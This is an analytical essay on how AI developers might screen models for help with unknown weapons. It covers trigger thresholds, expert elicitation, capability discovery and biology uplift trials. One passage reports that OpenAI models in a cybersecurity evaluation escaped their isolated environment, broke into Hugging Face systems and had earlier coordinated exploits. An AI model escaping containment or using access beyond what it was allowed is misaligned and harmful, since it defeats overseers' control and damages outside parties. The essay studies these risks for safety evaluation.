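Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model called Plover, which took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Three months later, the developer finishes training Dunlin, which took twice as many. Plover averaged 50% across the developer's twelve tests. Dunlin gets nearly the same scores as Plover on eleven of them, including 42% on programming, but scores 75% on a science test where Plover scored 55%. That is above the developer's trigger level of 70% for the science test, while Dunlin is below the trigger levels for all the other tests. Dunlin has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

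| Rule | Does it fire? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed score (METR's template) | Yes | The science score is above 70% |
| All listed scores | No | Eleven scores are below their levels |
| Average of 60 points | No | The average rises to about 52 |
| 50% on programming (Magic) | No | Dunlin scores 42% |
| Four times the effective compute (Anthropic, 2025) | No | The estimated rise is about 2.6 times |
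| Six months (Anthropic, 2025) | No | Three months have passed |
| "Significantly more capable" (Anthropic, 2026) | Probably not | One test improved, but the company decides |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU presumption) | Yes | Dunlin took 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Each doubling of effective compute (METR's example) | Yes | Training compute alone has doubled |

The figure of 2.6 is the doubling in compute multiplied by 2.8^(1/4) ≈ 1.3, which assumes that algorithms improved for three months at Anthropic's estimated average rate. Dunlin barely improved on eleven tests, so a measure of its actual performance might well give a lower figure.

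The three triggered rules have different consequences. Under METR's template, the developer moves to the fuller measures. Under the EU presumption, it takes on the duties for systemic risk, and METR's example calls only for a lighter evaluation. Two of the three rules would be triggered even if the science score had not changed. The EU presumption would have had no new effect if Plover had already been above 10²⁵ operations.

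In a search for unknown weapons, the jump in Dunlin's score in one science may be the developer's most useful finding about the model. But the jump is obscured in the average score, and the compute rules don't measure it. Developers can still use compute to decide when to run the tests, but they should also consider the score in each field when deciding whether to follow up.

### Any score or all scores

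METR's template requires a model to stay below every level, so reaching any one of them triggers the fuller measures. A developer could instead wait until a model has reached all of them. That would cause fewer false alarms, but it would almost always miss a model that is dangerous in one field and mediocre elsewhere. A developer could also avoid the trigger by neglecting a single test.

An any-score rule has the opposite problem of flagging too many harmless models. Suppose each of twelve tests wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Test scores tend to rise and fall together, as Epoch AI's correlations showed, so the real figure would probably be lower, though still above 5%. Adding tests to cover more sciences raises it further, so a developer who needs broad coverage to look for unknown weapons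 would face many false alarms.

Requiring two high scores out of twelve would cut the false alarms to about 12% on the same assumptions, but a model with a single hazardous strength might then be missed. It seems better to run a second, different test in the field where the first score was high. If that test also had an independent error rate of 5%, about 3% of harmless models would be flagged in at least one field, and a model that was strong in one science would usually still be caught. The errors may not be independent, because a model that had seen a field's standard exam questions in training could score above its real ability on both tests.

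### How much margin to leave

A developer usually sets a trigger below the level that worries it, because tests understate ability and models keep improving between checks. Under Samwald and colleagues' Code, signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for later improvements in capability, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

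Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a buffer of six times the effective compute between current models and a threshold. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise one.

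In the same revision, Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six. It had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and some had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. It concluded that frequent deadlines led to rushed elicitation. That is a good reason for a longer interval, since a poor test can miss a dangerous model however often a developer runs it. But a longer interval needs a larger buffer, because models can keep improving after the main training run. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements were worth a factor of three per year, or about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. A model just short of the fourfold limit could therefore have gained a factor of about 5.3 between checks under the old interval and 6.9 under the new one, which would have exceeded the old sixfold buffer.

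Nobody knows what level of research ability an unknown weapon requires, so nobody can say how far the trigger is from the danger. A developer can still allow for errors in its own measurements. In the earlier example, Heron's score rose from 52 to 67 with better elicitation. If the developer screened similar models only with plain prompts, it would have to lower its trigger from 60 to about 45 to catch the same ones. The developer can also allow for the growth in capability it expects before the next check. Under METR's template, developers forecast how much training compute would take a model past each level, which would give them time to recruit specialists before the follow-up is due.

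### Triggers on precursor capabilities

Some developers place the trigger on an easier ability that a model would need before it could have the hazardous one. In METR's template, testers look for a task that seems to be a prerequisite, so that a model that can't do it very likely lacks the hazardous ability too. They then have to show that the model can't do the task even after serious elicitation. Passing the task is only weak evidence of the hazardous ability, but it triggers direct testing for that ability.

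Anthropic's 2025 policy had such a precursor for automated AI research, the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. While models fell short of it, Anthropic considered the more advanced research abilities ruled out. Once a model reached it, the company would begin testing for those abilities and aim to have stronger security in place. In the original policy, a similar level of autonomy had required stronger safeguards immediately. Anthropic had chosen that level to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and later decided that it didn't justify those safeguards. A developer worried about unknown weapons also doesn't yet know what the threats are, so Anthropic's experience is a reason to have such a trigger prompt further study and to leave safeguards for later.

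The 2026 policy has a threshold for AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy, robotics and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation.

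This is too high for a screen, because a model could help a weapons team long before it could replace one. The test of pace also measures the wrong thing for a screen. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. Such a model could still be a very good research assistant to a weapon-maker. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding mitigations, might be sensible, but it doesn't define any.

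General research skills are the most likely early sign that a model could help develop an unknown weapon. A skilled team may need only engineering help, so a developer would want one trigger for engineering ability and another for research judgement. Using two triggers would also send more harmless models to the targeted weapons-risk assessment.

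## Choosing what to test when no threat is named

Crossing the trigger shows that a model is strong at research, but it doesn't show in which field the model could do harm. Few developers can review every field, and Heron's reviewers looked at only two.

A developer can choose what to test in at least five ways. It can keep a fixed list of threats with a procedure for adding new ones, follow up on the scores that rose most, work backwards from what weapons do, ask a panel of experts, or explore the model's abilities without a set target. Companies and regulators already use some form of each, but nearly always to study a named threat.

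### A fixed list with room for additions

Under Samwald and colleagues' Code, every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. To find any others, the signatory works through three steps:

1. It lists risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on general research, such as literature reviews, forecasts and expert panels, on experience with similar models, including near misses, and on anything relevant from the EU's AI Office.
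2. It analyses each risk. Relevant features include whether the harm would spread quickly, be hard to reverse, or let a few people injure many.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic and writes scenarios for them.

An unknown weapon could quite easily qualify as an added risk under this procedure. It would probably have several of the features in the second step, and the Code's list of hazardous capabilities covers CBRN weapons and "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". Signatories must define measurable capability levels for the four named risks, but they may use other criteria for an added risk if levels don't suit it. A signatory could therefore add "weapons from fields we have not reviewed" without defining a capability level for it.

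The first step is the weak point because someone has to think of a risk before it can be listed. In METR's example framework, the company always selects the four named risks and adds others by judging their potential impact and their link to advanced capabilities. A company in a hurry could complete that exercise without adding any risks to the original four.

Some companies also set strict conditions for adding threats. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's policy, includes a catastrophic outcome only if someone can identify a causal pathway to it and define a scenario that testers can simulate. Meta also lists some outcomes that need more research before anyone can measure them, so a partly understood threat can be recorded before it meets those conditions. In a footnote, Meta acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario.

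### Following the largest gains

A developer can instead compare a new model with the last one it reviewed, field by field, and have reviewers examine the fields where scores rose most. Dunlin's score on one science test rose from 55% to 75% while its other eleven scores barely changed, so the reviewers would examine that science. This method needs no list of threats, and it adds almost no work because the developer has already run the tests.

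Meta does something similar for known threats. It compares each model's performance with expectations based on similar models and uses the results to trigger further evaluations. For example, once a model reaches a certain standard of coding, Meta would typically test it for cybersecurity risks. The link between coding and cyberattacks is familiar, but nobody has yet linked an unknown weapon to a particular capability, so reviewers have to start from the science and ask what a strong assistant in that field could make possible.

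Chance can easily produce a large gain in one field. Suppose each of twelve tests has 100 questions, and the old and new models are equally good, with a true score of 50% on each. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores on one test is √(2 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 7 points. If the tests are independent, the largest of the twelve differences will average about 11 or 12 points in the new model's favour. Dunlin's gain of 20 points is well above that, but a developer that always investigated the field with the biggest gain would often be responding to chance. Repeating the top few tests with fresh questions would rule out most of these chance gains.

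Raw points also understate progress when scores are already high. One remedy is to compare log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. Dunlin's rise from 55% to 75% is a gain of 0.90 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 96% in another field is a gain of 0.98. A developer that compared only points would send its reviewers to the first field and overlook the second.

Gains also depend on what a company trains its models to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that training favours skills whose answers are easy to check, such as coding. Scores will therefore tend to rise fastest in fields with such answers, but there is no reason to expect a new weapon to come from one of those fields. The method also misses any field without a test, and any model that has been strong in a field for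 years but gains a dangerous use when somebody builds a new tool.

### Working backwards from what a weapon does

Meta starts its threat modelling with the outcomes it wants to prevent, then works out scenarios that could lead to them and the abilities a model would need to contribute. Meta's reason is that catastrophic outcomes change less over time than AI capabilities do. But all the outcomes it lists fall under cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of control.

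For an unknown weapon, a developer has to start from what all weapons have in common. Any weapon must be able to cause harm, reach its target and get past existing defences, and somebody must be able to produce it. The developer can draw a grid with these four functions down the side and research fields across the top, then ask for each cell whether a breakthrough in the field would make the function much easier. This gives a list of relevant fields, with a reason for each, which the developer can compare with the model's scores to see which of those fields the model is strong in.

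In CSIS's account of dangerous capabilities, a particular actor can achieve a particular harm once its money, skills and materials reach a threshold. A model adds to these resources, so how dangerous it is depends on what the actor already has. This approach still lacks that threshold, because nobody knows what it is for an undiscovered weapon. A developer can still pick an actor, such as a well-equipped laboratory, and assess what the model adds in each field. The developer might find that the model replaces years of experience in one field and almost nothing in another, but would not learn whether that help is enough to reach the threshold.

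A grid of four functions and forty fields has 160 cells, and specialists with some imagination could fill most of them, because nearly every applied science helps somebody produce or deliver something. It seems sensible to count a field only if it bears on the first function, causing harm, and to use the other three for ranking. The functions are also based on familiar weapons, so the grid could miss unfamiliar ones. For example, a grid drawn up in 1930 around physical injury would have had no place for an attack on computer networks.

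### Asking a panel of experts

Expert elicitation can combine the evidence from scores and grids with knowledge that neither contains. A company can do this informally by calling a few people it trusts, which is cheap but error-prone. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a more careful procedure that came out of Australian biosecurity work. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. The protocol is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then answer again.

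1. **Preparation.** A small team recruits a diverse panel and writes questions that specify the time, place and units. Where possible, it asks for frequencies, such as how many cases out of 100, because people misread these less often than bare probabilities.
2. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the questions and answers alone. For a quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies within the range. For the probability of a single event, the expert gives only the first three. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider evidence for both before they settle on a number.
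3. **Discuss.** The experts see how their answers compare. A facilitator helps them to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and question each other's reasoning. They don't try to reach a consensus.
4. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private answer.
5. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second answers mathematically.

The team also holds back background data until the discussion, because experts tend to anchor on any figure they see first.

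For each field, the team could ask experts to suppose that 100 competent groups spend a year on a hard but harmless problem, and to estimate how many more would solve it with Heron's help than without. An expert might give a best guess of 15 and be 80% sure that the number lies between 5 and 40. The team could also ask how likely it is that an advance in the field could lead to a new means of mass harm. Fields with high answers to both questions would go to the top of the list.

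Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), tested the procedure with questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would later measure. A group's combined estimate was almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion followed by a second round of estimates improved accuracy further. The researchers cite earlier studies in many fields in which experience, education and reputation did not predict who would judge well. They distinguish knowledge of a subject from the abilities to adapt it to new circumstances and to express it in numbers, which an expert may lack.

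Adapting knowledge is the skill that a search for unknown weapons needs most. Weapons specialists know existing weapons well but may know little about the science behind the next one. Choosing one expert for each field only partly solves this problem, because each expert will judge their field alone and nobody may be looking at the gaps between fields. The reef trial supports using large, mixed panels, but it is weaker evidence that such a panel would find the right field, because the reef questions were specific and had answers within a short time. Nobody will be able to score a forecast about an undiscovered weapon for years, if ever. The team could add some questions that resolve soon, such as how the next model will score on a harmless test in each field, and give more weight to the people who answer those well. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues report that past performance on similar questions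 can identify the most valuable experts.

Combining the experts' answers can hide the most useful one. Suppose five experts give best guesses of 2, 3, 5, 5 and 40 for a field. The median is 5, so the field ranks lower, even though the expert who said 40 may be the only one who knows of a route to harm. A combined estimate is suitable when the goal is an accurate number, but a developer looking for overlooked dangers should also keep the experts' written reasons and review at least some fields where only one expert is alarmed.

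The procedure also takes two weeks to four months to prepare, according to the practical guide by Hemming and colleagues, and a panel then needs two to six weeks to answer at most 20 to 30 questions. A developer that started recruiting a panel after a model crossed the trigger could wait nearly half a year for a list of fields, and might have a new model by then. It would do better to keep a standing panel and ask it only about what has changed.

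Between rounds, the panel needs new candidates. *Horizon scanning* is a regular, broad search of papers, patents, funding decisions and incident reports for early signs of change. It produces a short list of developments, with a note on why each may matter. Microsoft uses it alongside literature reviews, outside experts and incident monitoring to look for risks that its policy doesn't yet track. A scan can bring in a field that no panellist works in. But it finds what people are already writing about, so it is more likely to pick up a fashionable field than one that few people write about.

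### Exploring what the model can do

The other methods depend on what people think to ask. In open-ended testing, testers set the model varied tasks and watch for abilities they didn't expect. Samwald and colleagues' Code requires some of this in every full assessment, to find unexpected behaviours and the limits of a model's capabilities. However, the requirement applies to analysing risks the signatory has already identified. Testers looking into cyberattacks may explore freely, but they are unlikely to test the model on materials science.

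Automated exploration can test a wider range of abilities. In 2025 Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune published Automated Capability Discovery, a method in which one language model invents tasks for a second model, which may be a copy of itself. The first model uses earlier tasks and results to try to propose something new. The second attempts the task, and the system scores the attempt automatically. The researchers tried the method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and it produced thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader areas of strength and failure. They also surveyed people to check the automatic scoring and found high agreement.

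The output would give a developer a map of the model's strengths that doesn't depend on existing benchmarks, so it could reveal a skill in an obscure field that has no test. But the map is limited to what the first model can come up with, and most of the strengths it shows will be harmless. Someone would still need the grid or the panel to decide which of the dozens of areas deserves a reviewer.

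Checking what a model produces also takes far more work than generating it. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used genomic language models, which are trained on DNA sequences, to design viruses that infect bacteria. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes, and the researchers synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them. They recovered 16 working viruses, or about 5% of those tested. The result revealed a surprising AI capability, but establishing it took expert researchers, specially adapted models and a laboratory. An automated explorer that only reads the subject model's answers could not have told the working designs from the others.

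Unplanned behaviour can also be informative if someone follows it up. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS cites a timeline according to which models in training had coordinated exploits weeks earlier, when OpenAI had accidentally set them impossible tasks. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. It should have treated the earlier episode as a finding about what the models could do together, not only as a software fault. A developer that explores its models needs someone whose job is to follow up such surprises and add the relevant fields to the list. It also needs strong containment, because exploration requires giving a capable model freedom.

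### Two weapons that came from elsewhere

Researchers discovered both nuclear fission and nerve agents while pursuing other goals. In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying what happens when neutrons strike uranium, and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for better insecticides when he made a compound so toxic to people that the German army developed it as a weapon.

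The table gives a rough judgement of whether each method would have led reviewers to examine nuclear physics in 1933 or insecticide chemistry in 1935.

| Method | Nuclear physics, 1933 | Insecticide chemistry, 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | No | Partly: poison gas was a known threat, insecticides were not |
| Largest gains | Probably yes | Probably not |
| Working backwards | Yes, with several wrong fields | Yes, with several wrong fields |
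| Expert panel | Divided | Only with the right people on it |
| Open exploration | Only at the moment of discovery | Only at the moment of discovery |

A list of weapons written in 1935 would have included poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned in war. Tests based on that list would have measured whether somebody could make the gases armies had already used, but Schrader was not trying to make any of them.

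Looking for threats in the fields with the largest gains would have worked well for fission. Physicists discovered the neutron and split nuclei with an accelerator in 1932, so anyone tracking progress by field would have seen nuclear physics advancing quickly. Insecticide chemistry had no comparable burst of discoveries to attract attention.

It works best to start from a harm and work backwards to the research that could produce it. Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms hold far more energy than any chemical explosive, so a search for new ways to cause harm would have led to atomic physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction of neutrons could release that energy, although he didn't know which element would sustain one. Nerve agents came out of pesticide research, which anyone could have identified by asking which researchers were looking for substances that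 kill in small amounts.

The experts of the time would have disagreed. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist, called talk of power from atoms "moonshine", a remark that set Szilard thinking. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that a uranium nucleus might break into large pieces, and physicists largely ignored her. A panel that averaged its members' answers might well have followed Rutherford, but if it had also kept the dissenters' reasons, it would have had a record of Szilard's argument five years before fission was discovered.

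Both discoveries came from open exploration, but it gave no advance warning, because Hahn, Strassmann and Schrader found the hazard in the course of the research itself. A developer whose model made such a discovery during testing would learn which field to test at the same moment it obtained the dangerous result.

These judgements are much too easy to make today, because whoever fills in the table knows the answers and can describe the functions and fields to fit them. The same backwards reasoning also led people astray. In 1935 the British Air Ministry asked the engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether a radio "death ray" was possible. It wasn't, though the inquiry led to radar. Other promising fields that never produced a weapon are less well recorded, so the two cases can't show how many wasted reviews each method would have caused. Hindsight also makes it easier to choose how broadly to define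 a field. "Chemistry" would have been correct in 1935, but too broad to help anyone decide what to fund. A fairer test would be for developers to record their rankings now, with dates and reasons, and compare them later with what happened.

The nerve agent case does offer one lesson that depends less on hindsight. In the early 1950s, British chemists working on pesticides came across another family of nerve agents. By then, pesticide research was already known to be a route to nerve agents, so pest control belonged on any fixed list. Such a list can prevent a known route from causing a second surprise, although it can't include a route nobody has discovered yet.

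### Splitting a limited budget

No method is reliable enough to get the whole budget, and the listed threats need their own tests in any case. To choose what else to test, a developer could collect candidate fields from the gains, the grid, the scans and exploration, and have the panel rank them. The developer could then review the fields near the top and a few chosen at random from the rest.

Suppose one of forty fields is hazardous and there is budget for eight reviews. The panel puts a 50% chance on the hazardous field being among its top six, 10% on it being one of the next two, and 40% on it being among the remaining 32. For simplicity, assume that a review always finds the hazard if it is there.

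| Plan | Panel is right | All fields equally likely | Hazard is outside the panel's top eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eight fields | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Top six and two at random | 53% | 20% | 6% |

The second figure in the first column is 50% plus 2/34 of the other 50%. The random picks lower the chance of reviewing the hazardous field by 7 percentage points if the panel is right, and don't change it if the panel's ranking is worthless. They help when the panel overlooks a hazardous field, and they help more as more models are reviewed. A developer that reviews only the top eight fields will miss a hazard outside them in every model, unless the ranking changes. If it also reviews two random fields for each new model, with no repeats, it has a 59% chance of having reviewed the hazardous field after ten models and will have covered all 34 fields after seventeen. If it draws afresh each time,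 the chance after ten models is 45%, so it's better to put the fields in a random order once and work through them.

This random share checks the developer's choice of fields for a model that has crossed the trigger, while the audit sample covers models that passed the screen. If random reviews find hazards that the panel ranked low, the panel needs new members or new questions. A run of reviews that find nothing is much less informative. Twenty such reviews are still compatible, at the 95% level, with hazards in about 14% of the fields the developer draws from (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14).

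A quarter of the budget is a reasonable starting point, but that figure doesn't follow from the arithmetic. A developer that trusts its panel could spend less, or give the random fields shorter reviews. A larger share is easier to justify in the first years, when nobody knows how good the panel is.

### Does the list itself spread dangerous ideas?

A list of fields that might produce new weapons could also help somebody who wants one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. Even without technical detail, a list from a leading AI company, backed by a panel of scientists, could draw the attention of states or terrorists to a field they had ignored. The panel's discussions would be more dangerous than the list because they would explain why each field was on it.

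The objection applies to some methods much more than others. Scores on harmless science tests reveal almost nothing about weapons. The backwards method and the panel produce reasons as well as names, and an attacker could use the reasons. Exploration is the most hazardous, since its records may contain the dangerous result.

One response is to keep the list coarse. Naming a field such as materials science does not help an attacker, though naming a specific mechanism might. IDEA can run largely on broad questions, such as how much a model would speed up harmless work in a field. Only a few people would then need to discuss how an advance might cause harm. A coarse list makes the follow-up harder, because reviewers have to find the dangerous part of a broad field themselves.

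Companies can also limit who sees the details. Meta publishes its threat scenarios without the individual steps or a full list of the abilities required, and says that some of its workshops must include government officials. Under Samwald and colleagues' Code, signatories publish only summaries, and may remove anything that would undermine their safety measures. The Code also accepts tests that use stand-ins for classified material. But outsiders then can't judge whether the company chose sensible fields. This matters more here than for known threats, because choosing the fields is most of the task when no threat is named.

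Others reply that an attacker with access to a strong model could ask it for such a list, so the developer's list adds little risk. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker would have no expert panel to help, and a developer may be able to train its public models to refuse the request. But they are right that avoiding the question gives only limited protection, and the developer needs to know before its users do whether a model is good enough to find the field.

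Withholding information can also reveal it. In 1939 Szilard asked other physicists not to publish their results on fission, and in 1940 American journals began to hold back such papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A company that published the fields it reviewed every year and then left one out could send the same signal. It would be safer to publish the method and the number of reviews from the start, but never the names of the fields. If the names leak, the randomly chosen fields make it slightly harder to tell which ones were chosen deliberately. But if two of eight fields were chosen at random, an outsider who guessed that a given field was chosen deliberately would still be right three times out of four.

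## What follows the trigger: targeted tests and monitoring

Once a developer has chosen which fields to review, it has to test how much the model would help someone do harm in them. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of test, both of which go deeper than comparing general scores. A *bottleneck assessment* checks whether the model can supply one difficult thing an attacker needs. In a *threat simulation*, people using the model, or the model alone, work through a safe imitation of a large part of the attack. In principle, a developer tests bottlenecks first and simulates the threat only if the model overcomes all of them, but in practice it may run both at once. If it can't write either test, it can monitor how people use the model.

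### Testing one difficult step

For a bottleneck assessment, specialists study past attempts to build a weapon and decide which skills or knowledge held people back. Testers then write tasks that require those skills and compare the model's results with those of human experts. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the tools and prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. If a novice with the model still falls well below expert level, the developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains.

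A failed test can rule out a whole scenario. If every route to the harm requires a certain skill and the model can't supply it, the model doesn't make the harm possible for someone who lacks that skill. Passing the test shows much less, because the attacker may still lack materials, equipment or some other skill.

The weak point is the claim that every route needs the skill. Suppose specialists know two routes to a harm, both of which need the same rare laboratory technique, and Heron can't help with it. That rules out the two known routes, but a third might not use the technique. Specialists who have studied a known weapon for decades can be fairly confident that they haven't missed an easier route, but they haven't identified any route to an unknown weapon. The Forum gives an example of the same error within biology, where experts agree that thinking up a new threat is a bottleneck, but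 a model that fails a test of this ability may still help in ways that nobody tested.

A developer can fall back on testing skills that almost any new weapon would require. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists five abilities to test in biology, and two of them are mostly general research skills: reasoning like an expert scientist, for example by predicting the results of unpublished experiments, and running cycles of research independently. Testers could write harmless versions of these tests for any field, such as asking Heron to predict the results of materials experiments that a laboratory has finished but not published. This would measure Heron's ability in materials science much better than the first-stage score does, but it would still use research ability as a proxy for weapons risk, so the testers would have to judge separately whether a weapon-maker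 could use Heron's help.

### Simulating the whole attempt

A threat simulation tests whether a model helps with the whole sequence of steps, so it doesn't depend on anyone identifying the right bottleneck. In the usual design, some participants have the model and others have only ordinary resources, and the difference between their results is called *uplift*. Uplift is a number, so a developer can combine it with estimates of how many people would attempt the attack and how often they would succeed outside the test.

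But designing a simulation takes more knowledge of the threat than a bottleneck assessment does. The organisers need to know the sequence of steps and the kind of person who would attempt them. They also need a measure of success and a harmless substitute for the dangerous product. Nobody can supply these for an unknown weapon.

Even for a known threat, the result needs careful interpretation. The organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, so the trial's success rate overstates a real attacker's chance of success. A small trial can also miss a real effect by chance. Because simulations take so many resources, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, instead of for each new model.

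### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers describe it as the largest and longest of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

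The participants' five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main outcome measure in advance.

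That outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily have arisen by chance (*P* = 0.759).

Too few people finished for this comparison to show much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models seriously hindering participants or helping them considerably.

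Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that models help at all. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, people with models were also more likely to reach the step, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group. Models from mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help, but the evidence is not strong, because the pooled analysis was unplanned and its interval is wide.

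The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, co-funded the trial. Each of the two funders had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but neither had authority over it. Blind assessment and advance registration protect well against bias in the main result.

A written test would have produced a more alarming result. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is a plausible bottleneck, and a developer who tested only that would have concluded that models had largely removed it. In the laboratory, participants also had to handle cells and notice their own mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong answers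 about which DNA sequences and materials to use.

The trial doesn't establish what current models can do, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. It is even less informative about unknown weapons. The first people to develop one would almost certainly be trained scientists, who can recognise a model's errors and ask better questions, so weak results with novices don't show that a model is safe for experts to use. A trial with experts would need a different task. Nobody knows the steps to an unknown weapon, so the organisers would have to choose a hard but harmless research problem. The trial would show how much the model speeds up research in one field, but it couldn't show much more without a known threat to simulate.

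### Anthropic's test for novel weapons

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is the closest existing example of a test for weapons that don't exist yet, although it covers only chemistry and biology. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential. With this model, a well-funded team could take such a weapon from design to use without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

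In June 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card. It released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with more safeguards. The table covers the main evidence on novel weapons.

| Test | Who or what took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Biology and chemistry specialists from inside and outside the company | Help close to specialist level in some areas, but few new ideas |
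| Biological scenario trial | Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user | Moderate to high help on most steps; critical gaps in every plan |
| Chemical trial | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate help |
| Crop protection exercise | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
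| Sequence design | The model alone, compared with 57 skilled people | Above the 90th percentile at prediction; above the 75th at design |
| Virus shell prediction | The model alone, compared with other AI models | Best median result of any model tested |

Half of these tests were about harmless research. In the crop exercise, the teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease, and graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In the two automated tests, the model predicted how well unpublished biological sequences would function and, in one test, also designed better ones. Anthropic calls success on each of these necessary but insufficient for the abilities it worries about. So in the most developed case, even the second stage relies heavily on research proxies.

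Anthropic treats the crop exercise as its strongest piece of evidence that the model might be over the threshold, because access to the model seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage. The worry is reasonable, but six teams is a small sample. Even if all six had been equally good, the three generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Every team also had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' lead would have been without it.

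Specialists at Anthropic wrote up the findings, colleagues commented on them, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Outside experts ran some of the tests and graded others, but they didn't decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The officer concluded that it had not, though Anthropic calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It gives two main reasons. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, carrying out plans in which it had found flaws and overlooking how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic also argues that AI models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and that only people with considerable scientific and AI expertise can get the best results from them. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological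 designs would work, so the reviewers judged only whether they seemed plausible on paper.

The two main weaknesses resemble what Kirgis and colleagues saw when Claude Opus 4.8 attempted open-ended AI research. The model carried out the work competently but had poor judgement about what was worth pursuing. This agreement is some support for using harmless research as a proxy, although it comes from only two very different tests of two models from one company. A general screen that scored research judgement separately might have predicted the main finding of the weapons assessment.

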